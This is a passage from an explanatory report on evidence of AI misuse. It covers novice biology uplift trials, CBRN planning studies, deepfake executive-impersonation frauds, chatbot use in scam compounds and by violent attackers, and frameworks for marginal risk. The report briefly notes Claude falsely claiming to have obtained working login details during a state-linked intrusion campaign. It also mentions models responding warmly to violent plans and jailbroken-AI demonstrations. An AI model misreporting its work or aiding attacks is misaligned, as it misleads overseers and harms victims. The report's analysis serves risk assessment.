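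AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the internet group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed the main benefit of AI, which was finding the right source. This explanation is uncertain because part of the task's instructions was also missing by accident. If it is right, AI adds less for people who already have a good document.

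### How both results can be true

The two studies measured different things. A novice can get full marks on a written test by copying the model's answer without understanding it, and Zhang and colleagues' analysis of writing style suggests that many participants did roughly that. Laboratory work still requires the novice to carry out the advice, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough for the model to help.

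Laboratory work also has many stages, so a model can double the number of people who understand the next step without greatly increasing the number who finish. Active Site's results fit this explanation, since the AI group was ahead at nearly every intermediate step. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, presumably because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like and how to handle it.

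*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial published in November 2026, attributes part of the novices' difficulty to bad advice. Many people had concluded that hand skills were the main obstacle. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right starting materials before doing anything by hand. This choice needs only a computer, so AI ought to have been good at it.

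Poor hand skills explain fewer of the failures than the original analysis suggests. In that analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials, and only 12 of them, about one in five, completed the task. But the notebooks show that many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Others chose the right materials but the wrong method. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded.

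Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the lab work. Even so, their finding makes the trial less reassuring. If novices had failed only because they lacked practical lab skills, a better language model would not help them much. But developers can correct wrong advice, and in the reanalysis, models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly worded questions better.

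### Earlier trials

Before 2025, studies of uplift mostly tested planning on paper. In 2023, a classroom exercise with no control group showed that students without scientific training could get worrying information from chatbots. RAND then ran a controlled study with models from the summer of 2023. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, 15 small teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64). With so few teams, only a very large effect could have been significant.

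OpenAI ran a larger study in early 2024, in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Participants given AI used a version of GPT-4 that refused less than the public one. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with AI scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with AI scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

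A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico was one of the first to test novices in a laboratory rather than on paper. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, which takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

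This difference is too small to mean much. If AI had no effect, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least this large about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The result after a second attempt is unclear, because the text implies that two people in the control group had succeeded by then but gives the total as three.

The researchers' observations are more useful than their success rates. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could see and speak, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model did not make this mistake, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies of this kind should describe how AI helps rather than pursue statistical significance, because people and laboratories vary too much. Such descriptions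 can show developers where to intervene, but they do not replace a comparison with people working without AI, because someone who got good advice from AI might have found the same advice on a website.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear plans

Nearly all research on uplift has been about biology. The main exception is a study by Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon. They recruited 527 non-experts, who typically had some university-level training in the relevant science but no degree in it. Each person played an invented attacker and wrote a plan involving a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Some had only a search engine, some had a search engine and an unreleased AI model, and some wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on the next. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

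The researchers counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who started a plan with AI and for those who revised one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further and strengthened its filters, and in a repeat test the radiological uplift fell below the threshold.

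Gupta and colleagues also asked the specialists whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. For chemical weapons, 69 per cent of the rated material reached that level, compared with 68 per cent for radiological weapons. Yet the chemical plans showed no material uplift. This is the best evidence that instructions can be impressive without providing uplift. An audience at a demonstration of that model would probably have found its chemical and radiological advice equally alarming.

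The model may still have helped somewhat in the three fields where it gave no material uplift, because that standard would exclude a small effect. In the chemical field, people who revised their plans with AI improved the practical side, such as avoiding detection. But nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of that improvement may come from having a second day to think. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

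The results of these tests also depend on what the control group may use. *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the American developer Reflection published in November 2026, describes a small planning trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. This comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to release another model, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps novices beyond what they could find on the internet.

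### Newer models

The most obvious objection to relying on the Active Site trial is that its models are old. Participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only for roughly the last two weeks. Models have improved greatly since then, including on biology tests, and Rodriguez and colleagues found direct evidence that newer ones avoid some of the errors that held people back.

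Developers' own assessments have also changed. According to R&D World, Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.1 may lower the barriers to making a biological or chemical weapon for someone with a basic technical background. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, adds that this general-use version has extra safeguards against certain high-risk tasks in biology. The warning applies to people with some training, not complete beginners, and does not measure how often they would succeed.

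There is also reason to doubt that a repeat of the trial would find a dramatic change. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a success rate with AI of only 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030. But they had overestimated AI the first time and may have overcorrected. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate how fast models improve on written tests.

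Only another laboratory trial can settle the matter, and such trials are slow. Righetti reports that the first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that developers released four leading models while it ran. He proposes a new trial every six months to check whether the quicker written tests still predict what people can do. He says this schedule only makes sense when a company can partly reverse a model's release, for example by tightening the safeguards. An open-weight developer would need the results before publishing the weights. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models but is still at an early stage.

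### Unskilled users and blocked answers

Another objection is that the participants did not use the models as well as they could have. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model identify the fault. Zhang and colleagues' study also supports this objection, because the models scored higher on their own than when people used them. A determined user with more practice, or with software designed for laboratory work, might benefit more.

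But Hong and colleagues found that neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of pictures they uploaded predicted success at growing cells. This does not rule out a benefit from heavier use, since people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Between the second and the eighth week, people with AI came to think it helped less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Anyone who judges these models from a demonstration is in a similar position to the group without AI.

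A trial should also measure the effect of users' low skill with AI models, because most real novices would be unskilled too. As Righetti puts it, the result combines what the model can do with people's ability to use it. The result fairly describes the average novice of mid-2025 but is weaker evidence of the best a novice could achieve.

Safeguards could have lowered the scores in some studies, but they are unlikely to explain the Active Site result, because the companies had switched off the filters that block dangerous biology and the tasks were harmless. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, though a lack of complaints doesn't prove that the models answered everything. Refusals seem to have been a bigger problem in RAND's early study, where teams used the public versions of the models, so its result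 may understate what a model without safeguards could have done.

For the same reason, the trials without filters are most relevant to downloaded models with their safeguards removed. A person who asks a hosted model about the same subjects may get less help. R&D World reports, for example, that Fable 5.1 passes flagged questions about life-science research to another model, Opus 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer might deter an attacker better than a refusal, which only sends the user elsewhere. Such an answer would also mislead any honest researcher whose question was wrongly flagged.

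### Students and determined attackers

The participants in the Active Site trial were paid volunteers, and four-fifths were undergraduates. An attacker might be more motivated, work longer hours and keep trying for years. The rules also prevented participants from studying the subject between sessions or asking another person for help, though a novice attacker could do both.

In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. The organisers provided the laboratory, the equipment and all the materials, which an attacker would have to acquire without attracting attention. They also divided the work into separate tasks with clear goals, and participants could have their samples tested. The virus is simpler to produce than influenza and cannot multiply by itself. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that anyone who succeeded could set up a laboratory or finish a whole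 project alone.

It is unclear whether these differences would raise or lower the uplift, which is the gap between success rates with and without AI. A more determined person would probably succeed more often in both cases. If motivation mainly helps people persist with difficult reading, it might replace some of what AI provides. Twenty-five of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Excluding them did not materially change the main result.

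### Help for experts

Some critics of the trial think it tested the wrong people. Experts already have the manual skills that novices lack, can tell when a model is wrong, and know which question to ask next. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of the field, suggests that how much AI helps may depend on how much the user already knows, and that specialists could use it to work in a neighbouring subject. A chemist who needs some virology might gain more than a virologist or a beginner.

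A small uplift among beginners does not rule out a large one among people with some training. Real help won't be uniform, but suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success. A novice's chance of success would rise by 2 points, from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, and an expert's by 6 points, from 90 per cent to about 96 per cent. Someone with partial training would gain 26 points, going from 30 per cent to 56 per cent.

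The evidence on experts so far comes from written work and is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists with doctorates seemed to gain more than students, though the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes trials of how much AI helps people with a virology procedure and a catastrophic scenario. Biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable. When Kevin Esvelt asked biologists in 2025 to predict the effects of an unfamiliar biological hazard, those with AI did slightly worse, partly because false statements from the models misled them.

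It is also unclear whether experts benefit much from AI in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, published in September 2026, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with laboratory work. These were honest researchers with proper facilities, and their experiments may be slow for reasons that advice cannot change, such as the time cells take to grow.

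No published trial has compared trained biologists with and without AI on work in a physical laboratory. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such trials now, because they will be harder to run than the one with novices. Experts are more difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the task is original research, and skilled people working on sensitive problems need much closer supervision.

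## What recorded cases of misuse show

Recorded cases involve real offenders, whereas the participants in uplift trials are volunteers who mean no harm. A recorded case can support three claims about AI. The first is that the offender used it. The second is that the offender needed it, meaning that the crime would have failed or never started without it. The third is that AI made the harm worse, for instance by adding victims or increasing the loss, which can be true even if the offender didn't need it.

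Investigators can often prove from a chat log or recording that an offender used AI. But they can't show that the offender needed it, or that it made the harm worse, without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Incident reports seldom cover this, so readers can easily assume that AI made a difference just because the offender used it.

### The Arup fraud

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in Hong Kong in January 2024. An employee of the British engineering firm Arup joined a video meeting with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He then sent fraudsters HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. Arup confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the fraud involved fake voices and images.

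Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan of the Hong Kong police told reporters that everyone in the video meeting except the victim was an impersonation, and that the videos were recordings that included no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator in June 2024, describes the case without naming the company. The victim, an employee, received an email about confidential transactions, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. The fraudsters had made the meeting from video and speech they found online. They told him to make payments, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. He made 15 transfers, and the fraud came to light about a week after the first contact, when he checked with head office.

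The fraudsters therefore used AI, but they may not have needed it. People impersonated executives to obtain payments long before deepfakes existed, and some still take larger sums with less effort. In April 2026 the chief executive of a Singapore firm transferred US$36.3 million after a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman of the company's headquarters. Fintech News Singapore does not mention AI in its description of the call, though the caller may have used a cloned voice.

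AI may well have made the Arup fraud worse. According to Fortune, the employee was suspicious at first but then put his doubts aside. If the video meeting changed his mind, the deepfake turned an unsuccessful phishing email into an enormous loss. But the fraudsters directed the payments by text message after the meeting, so ordinary persuasion also played a large part.

The meeting was a recording, so the case is weak evidence about real-time deepfakes. Hong Kong police recommend asking the other person to turn their head or testing them through conversation, and a recording would fail both tests.

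The police had recorded only two other deepfake frauds between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024. In one, a gang used face-swapping software and stolen identities to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. In the other, an employee of a trading company sent nearly HK$4 million after an almost 30-minute video meeting with a fake finance chief. The police believe this fraudster also altered public videos beforehand and played them during the meeting.

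### Two fake meetings in Singapore

The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a similar fraud in March 2025, in which someone posing as a multinational company's chief financial officer contacted its finance director on WhatsApp. A supposed lawyer then stressed the need for secrecy, and the finance director had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom meeting with deepfakes of the chief executive and others, and a day later he sent more than US$499,000. When the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million, he realised what had happened and alerted his bank. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong secured all the money he had sent within two days.

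It is unclear whether these deepfakes were live, because the police confirmed their use but not how the fraudsters produced them. In the same month, Singapore's authorities warned businesses about fraudulent "live-streamed" Zoom calls. Finextra reports that the authorities believed the scammers had digitally altered their own appearance, which would mean live face swaps. But fraudsters can also play a recording in a live meeting, as some did in a more ambitious case the following year.

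In the 2026 case, someone posing as the secretary to Singapore's cabinet invited the victim to a Zoom meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a briefing on the Strait of Hormuz by fake versions of the president, the prime minister, Canada's foreign minister and others. The speakers' lips did not match their words, and all the speech came through a single account. The police concluded that the fraudsters had added fake speech to recorded video. At the end, the fake prime minister acknowledged the victim's presence, which must have made the recording seem live. Another supposed lawyer then asked for money. Fintech News Singapore puts the loss at S$4.9 million.

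In all these meetings, the fraudsters avoided much of what makes a real-time deepfake difficult. A guest at a briefing by senior people expects to listen, so the deepfakes did not have to answer questions convincingly. They made the requests seem authorized, while a person handled the details by phone or message. These frauds are less technically impressive than a live demonstration, but they show that criminals can profit from deepfakes that would fail in a conversation.

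### How many deepfake frauds there are

According to Fraunhofer's announcement of its deepfake warning system, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency reported more than 1,200 cases of video fraud like the 2025 one in January 2026, compared with 43 in January 2025. That would be a 28-fold increase in a year. However, Fraunhofer cites no publication by the agency and does not define a case, and the original count has not been found.

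Other official information makes the figure hard to believe as a count of deepfake frauds. In July, Singapore's Minister for Home Affairs, K Shanmugam, told a member of parliament that the police do not track reports of deepfakes impersonating public figures (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures*, 2026). He said that identifying AI-generated material often takes a detailed forensic examination, which may be unnecessary for the investigation and may be inconclusive.

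The number also looks too large. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 18,391 scam and cybercrime cases of all kinds between January and June, or about 3,065 a month. If Fraunhofer's figure were right, fake video calls would have made up almost two-fifths of an average month's cases. The figure may be a count of attempts, suspicious videos or failed identity checks instead of completed frauds. Without the original source, it is not good evidence of a rise in deepfake fraud.

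Hong Kong does count deepfake frauds separately, and the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) reports no deepfake-related scams from January to May 2026. The following figures from the two governments show that deepfakes play a small part in the official record.

| Place and period | What the authorities counted | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, January 2023 to May 2024 | Frauds involving deepfakes | 3 |
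| Hong Kong, January to May 2026 | Deepfake-related scams | 0 |
| Hong Kong, January to May 2026 | All technology crime | 11,565 |
| Singapore, 2025 | Scams impersonating government officials | 3,363 |
| Singapore, January to June 2026 | All scams and cybercrime | 18,391 |

Deepfake fraud may have occurred in Hong Kong even where the recorded count is zero. A victim who believed a cloned voice on the phone may never learn that it was synthetic, and police have little reason to find out. The Hong Kong government says its police keep no separate figures on blackmail involving AI because they regard AI as a tool, not a category of crime. That is a sensible way for police to classify crimes, but it leaves researchers with very little data.

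Companies that sell protection against deepfakes report much more dramatic figures. Pindrop, a voice authentication and deepfake detection company, reported a 1,210 per cent increase in AI-enabled fraud during 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+*. The figure comes from Pindrop's own data, in which traditional fraud rose by 195 per cent. The percentage means little without the starting number, because a rise from 10 cases to 131 is also a 1,210 per cent increase. Better detection can also raise the number of recorded cases even when the amount of fraud has not changed.

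ASIS International reports that another company, Shufti, expects deepfakes of documents to increase by 3,892 per cent in 2026. Such documents made up 11.9 per cent of the deepfake fraud Shufti tracked in 2025, so if the forecast is right, they alone will be almost five times all the deepfake fraud in its 2025 data. These companies mostly see attempts to pass identity checks, many of which presumably fail, while the police count crimes that people report. Both sets of figures can be accurate, but only the police figures are close to a count of victims. When CNA (2024) asked Singapore's Cyber Security Agency about a report by another vendor, Sumsub, the agency declined to comment on the contents but called the threat of deepfakes serious.

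### Falling fraud totals

Total fraud fell in both Singapore and Hong Kong in 2025, whereas it might be expected to rise if AI had made fraud much more effective. Singapore's scam cases dropped from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, and losses fell by 17.9 per cent to S$913.1 million (Singapore Police Force, *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*). Hong Kong's deception cases fell by 2.9 per cent in 2025, their first drop since 2019 (RTHK, *Scams see first drop since 2019*, 2026).

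AI could have harmed fraud victims despite the decline. Singapore's police cautiously credit their anti-scam measures and public education, which could have outweighed any help criminals got from AI. Trends also differed widely between kinds of fraud. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports that scams impersonating government officials more than doubled in 2025, and losses from them rose by about 60 per cent to S$242.9 million.

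Nine out of ten of these impersonation cases involved calls, but those calls didn't necessarily use voice cloning. A fraudster posing as an immigration officer has no need to copy a real officer's voice, because most people don't know what any particular officer sounds like. Cloning is more useful for imitating someone the victim knows.

Phishing is also increasing in Hong Kong. The police recorded 1,009 phishing scams in the first five months of 2026, almost as many as in the whole of 2025. AI may have contributed, since it makes fluent messages easy to produce, but the government's paper contains no analysis of the cause. Email scams also depend on written messages, but the police recorded only 38 of them in those five months, compared with 128 in the whole of 2025.

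### Chatbots in scam compounds

The best evidence that fraudsters use chatbots comes from people forced to work in scams. Reuters interviewed three former forced labourers from the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where criminal groups run online fraud on an industrial scale. All three said they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and write believable answers to victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan held for about four months on the Myanmar-Thailand border, called it "the most-used AI tool to help scammers".

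These first-hand accounts of routine use are better evidence than a demonstration in which a chatbot writes a scam email for a reporter, but three people are too few to show how common the practice is across the industry. The compounds could operate without chatbots, since a person can write a romantic message or follow a script. A chatbot probably helps most when a worker has to write in a language they barely know or keep up several conversations at once.

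It is hard to say how much additional money this brings in, because nobody has published a comparison of victims' losses to workers with and without a chatbot, and the criminals who have the data are unlikely to share it. In the phishing experiments, much of AI's advantage came from saving labour, but a compound that forces people to work saves less on wages than an ordinary employer would. Fluency in the victim's language, which a chatbot can provide, may be harder to obtain by force.

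American crime figures also don't separate fraud that used AI from fraud that didn't. Reuters cites FBI data showing that phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose more than eightfold in 2024, and that this age group lost at least $4.9 billion to online fraud. Better writing alone is unlikely to explain the eightfold rise, because AI-tailored emails got less than twice as many clicks as generic ones in the largest field experiment. An increase in the number of messages, or a change in how people report them, is a more likely explanation.

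The FBI warned in December 2024 that criminals were using generative AI to commit fraud on a larger scale and with less effort. Lawrence Zelvin, head of the cyberfraud unit at the bank BMO, told Reuters he was convinced that criminals now use AI for phishing. BMO blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees every month, but that count does not distinguish emails written by AI from those written by people.

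AI's share of phishing emails would be hard to estimate reliably. An analyst would need to tell AI text from human text in short messages, many of which imitate a company's standard wording. The analyst would also have to decide how much AI help counts, since a fraudster might write an email and have a chatbot correct the grammar. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether AI had increased the number of victims. If chatbots wrote half of all phishing emails, but those emails replaced an equal number that people used to write with the same success, AI would have saved criminals time without adding victims.

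### What AI companies can see

AI companies can tell whether AI was used in a fraud more easily than a bank can, because they have the account records. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that people use Claude to make their messages more believable, and that AI is increasingly part of every stage of a fraud. Anthropic says it has banned scammers who tried to run phishing campaigns with Claude. OpenAI has reported breaking up dozens of malicious networks.

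An AI company usually can't track a scam once the user copies the text into an email. It may know what its model wrote but not whether anyone received it, believed it or lost money. Its reports also cover only the users it caught, who may be less careful than the others. Companies choose which cases to publish, and can use them to advertise both their vigilance and the power of their models.

Outsiders may describe these cases more dramatically than the companies did. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude in a campaign of intrusions. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), a Politico article posted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, calls this the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack. Anthropic reported that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made the main decisions. It also acknowledged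 that Claude had sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

Even so, this case is stronger evidence that AI worsens the harm than most of the fraud cases are, because a small team could attack many more targets than it could have alone. The hackers probably did not need Claude to break into any one target, since state-backed intruders have other tools and skilled staff, but they may have lacked the people to attack so many organisations at once.

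### Violent attackers who consulted a chatbot

CivAI presents two violent incidents as early signs of what publicly available AI can enable. In January 2025 a man with Army experience blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked a chatbot about explosives, where to buy supplies and how to get a phone anonymously. In March 2025 a 16-year-old in Israel asked an AI system about different methods before trying to stab border officers.

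The Las Vegas attacker's questions show that he used AI in his planning, but CivAI's summary doesn't include what he learned from the answers. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but shops and phone sellers are easy to find with a search engine, and a man with military experience may already have known more about explosives than most people. There is little reason to think he needed a chatbot. It could have saved him time or made him more confident, but the public evidence does not establish either.

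The Israeli teenager needed even less technical help, because a knife attack requires almost no specialised knowledge. If the AI system made a difference, it more likely affected his choice of method or his willingness to go ahead. Sam Hunter of NCITE worries about the second possibility, having seen models respond warmly to violent plans. Testing whether that happened here would require the full conversation and some idea of what the teenager intended before it began, and CivAI provides neither.

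The third case is still an allegation. Politico reported in April 2026 that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had widened an investigation into OpenAI after a fatal shooting at Florida State University. The suspect had allegedly talked to ChatGPT about attacking the campus. Even if true, this would not show that the conversation gave him anything he needed. The case also raises the question of whether OpenAI should have noticed the conversation and warned someone, since a chat may be the only advance evidence of an attack even when it doesn't help the attacker.

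No one has published a comparison of the chatbot's answers with web search results for any of the three cases. Investigators could make one by giving the attacker's questions to someone with similar knowledge and a search engine, a method similar to the one Tech Against Terrorism used for its benchmark. The public would learn more about these attacks from the grades from this comparison alone than from another list of what the attackers typed.

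### Why the record can mislead in both directions

The public record probably misses most criminal use of AI. Victims cannot tell that a chatbot wrote the message they answered, and the police may not ask. Private use of open-weight models is particularly hard to detect, since no company receives the questions. Investigators may find a downloaded model if they search the offender's computer, but they need a suspect first. Known cases therefore over-represent people who used a popular hosted chatbot and left a record with its owner. Someone cautious enough to use a private model might also be a more capable attacker.

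Other biases make AI look more important than it was. A stabbing is a more unusual story if the attacker consulted a chatbot, so reporters have a reason to mention the chatbot even when it made no difference. They would be unlikely to write about an attacker's use of a search engine. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more criminals will have used one. If 40 per cent of a country's adults regularly used chatbots, investigators could expect to find chat logs for about four in ten attackers even if AI had no effect on violence.

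Databases can add to the confusion. In the OECD's incident monitor, an AI-generated explanation classifies the House demonstration of April 2026 as an incident "due to realized harm", although no attack took place. The monitor labels the explanation as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

These biases affect different kinds of crime, so they do not cancel out. The undercount is probably worst for fraud, because there are millions of messages and each gets little investigation. Violent attacks are rarer, and the police examine the attacker's devices carefully, so they are likely to find any use of a hosted chatbot. For those attacks, the greater risk is exaggerating what the chatbot contributed.

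### No known mass-casualty attack

There is no publicly known mass-casualty attack, such as the release of a biological or chemical weapon, in which instructions from an AI model were decisive. This counts against the most alarming view of present models. Suppose that 1,000 hostile people could already carry out such an attack with a chatbot's help, and each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. There would then be about ten attacks a year on average, and a year without any would be extremely unlikely.

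The absence of an attack says much less about a small risk. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

*P*(none) = e^(−λ*T*)

The models that Brent and McKelvey judged able to guide the development of a biological weapon came out in 2024, so *T* is roughly two years. If attacks happened once every ten years on average, there would be an 82 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. Two years without an attack rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1.5 a year, and a rate slightly below that would still be unacceptable. Even CivAI's estimate for 2026 is that just two people both could and would cause serious harm, so one year without such harm would not refute it.

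The calculation assumes that the rate stays the same and that the public would hear about every attack, but neither is certain. Preparing a biological attack could take years, so someone who began with a 2024 model might not be ready yet. A failed attempt could go unnoticed, and the authorities might keep a foiled plot secret. Newer models may also help more than those of 2024, so the rate over the past two years may not hold for the next two.

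Biological attacks that killed large numbers of people were already extremely rare before chatbots existed. One would expect their continued absence whether AI had added nothing to this very small risk or had doubled it.

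## Estimating how much risk public models add

A criminal could use a chatbot throughout a fraud and still steal no more than they would have stolen without it. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to what would have happened anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a six-step method for doing this for open-weight models. Its 25 authors, some of whom worked for organisations that publish or host such models, adapted the method from threat analysis in computer security.

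1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning the harm people already do without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Present the evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond with new or better measures.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

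The estimate of added risk depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues would accept a comparison with older technology, such as web search, or with hosted models, whose own safeguards can fail. A developer could also compare a new open-weight model with those already available, as Reflection did with Beam, but this can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of ten successive models increased the number of people capable of an attack by 10 per cent, each release would look almost harmless, but together they would multiply that number by about 2.6.

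Kapoor and colleagues graded one published analysis for each of seven kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Neither the spear-phishing paper nor the biosecurity paper contained evidence of added risk. They did conclude that open-weight image models had considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because people with no special skill could make them and nobody could withdraw the software. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but that was in early 2024, long before an open-weight model could build a complete cyberattack tool on its own.

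### The framework applied to phishing and to biological instructions

| Step | Spear phishing | Dangerous biological instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A fraudster with a list of addresses tailors an email to each person | An individual or small group tries to make a known virus |
| Existing risk | People already click on generic emails, and more often on an expert's | Attempts are very rare, though a few novices can learn similar work from the internet |
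| Existing defences | Spam filters, extra login checks, bank checks | Policing, checks on DNA orders, the difficulty of the work |
| Evidence of added risk | More clicks than generic emails, at very low cost | Large gains on written tests, no clear gain in the laboratory |
| Ease of defending | Proof of who sent an email, limits on what one account can reach | Stricter checks on DNA orders |
| Main assumption | More clicks lead to larger losses | Newer models and trained users would not change the result |

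Kapoor and colleagues say existing defences may already cover phishing, since email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. The Braunschweig experiment makes this doubtful, because a commercial filter flagged only one of almost 4,000 AI-written emails.

AI mainly makes phishing cheaper. GAO cites an academic study that found generative AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95 per cent, though the Braunschweig figures suggest a smaller saving where wages are low. Fraudsters can get most of this saving without open-weight models, because with a little effort they can get hosted chatbots to write phishing emails too. The main advantage of a downloaded model is that they don't risk losing an account.

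The phishing trials measure only whether people click, and neither they nor the police statistics show how much more money victims lose because of AI.

There is less evidence about biological instructions. The Active Site trial tested novices with models from mid-2025, and no published laboratory trial compares trained biologists with and without AI. The existing risk is also unclear, because so few people have tried to cause an epidemic that there is little basis for estimating how many would try if it became easier.

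Even the strength of existing defences is uncertain. Popular Science's *It’s easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*, written around the start of 2023, describes US guidelines that asked but did not require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their orders. An industry group had stricter rules, but companies outside it had perhaps 20 per cent of the world market. Jaime Yassif, who worked on the problem at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington think tank, said of that estimate, "We don't really know, to be honest".

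### CivAI's estimate of capable people

CivAI has published its own estimate of the danger. It gives the number of people who could carry out a dangerous activity in 2022, 2026 and 2028, and assumes that 0.001 per cent of them, or one in 100,000, would do so:

expected attackers = people able × share willing

The table shows CivAI's figures and the effect of changing each factor tenfold.

| | 2022 | 2026 | 2028 |
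|---|---|---|---|
| People able | 30,000 | 200,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Able and willing, at 0.001% | 0.3 | 2 | 15 |
| One factor ten times higher | 3 | 20 | 150 |
| One factor ten times lower | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Both factors ten times higher | 30 | 200 | 1,500 |
| Both factors ten times lower | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

CivAI rounds the 0.3 expected attackers for 2022 down to 0, which makes the later rise look more dramatic. If the number of capable people and the share who are willing are each wrong by a factor of ten, the result for 2026 could be anywhere from 0.02 to 200. If people act independently, an expected 2 attackers means an 86 per cent chance of at least one, while an expected 0.02 means a 2 per cent chance. The growth is less sensitive to error, because a rise from 30,000 to 200,000 capable people multiplies the expected number of attackers by almost seven whatever share is willing,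 provided that the newly capable are as willing as the rest.

CivAI does not explain how it reached any of these numbers. According to Gross, they refer to people who could recreate a virus like polio with publicly available tools and resources. In August 2025, Gross gave 200,000 as the number "today". CivAI's page gives the same number for 2026, although models improved a great deal in between.

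The figure for 2022 may come from a "back-of-the-napkin" estimate by Kevin Esvelt in Popular Science, though the match could be a coincidence. Esvelt thought perhaps 30,000 scientists could build a strain of pandemic influenza if someone supplied the DNA. The virologist Angela Rasmussen replied that far fewer people have the skills, and Milton Leitenberg, a biosecurity expert at the University of Maryland, called Esvelt's warnings to Congress "unbelievably exaggerated".

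CivAI gives no basis for the 0.001 per cent either, and does not say whether it is the share of people who would act in a given year or at any time in their lives. The choice between the two could change the estimated annual risk many times over.

### Who counts as able

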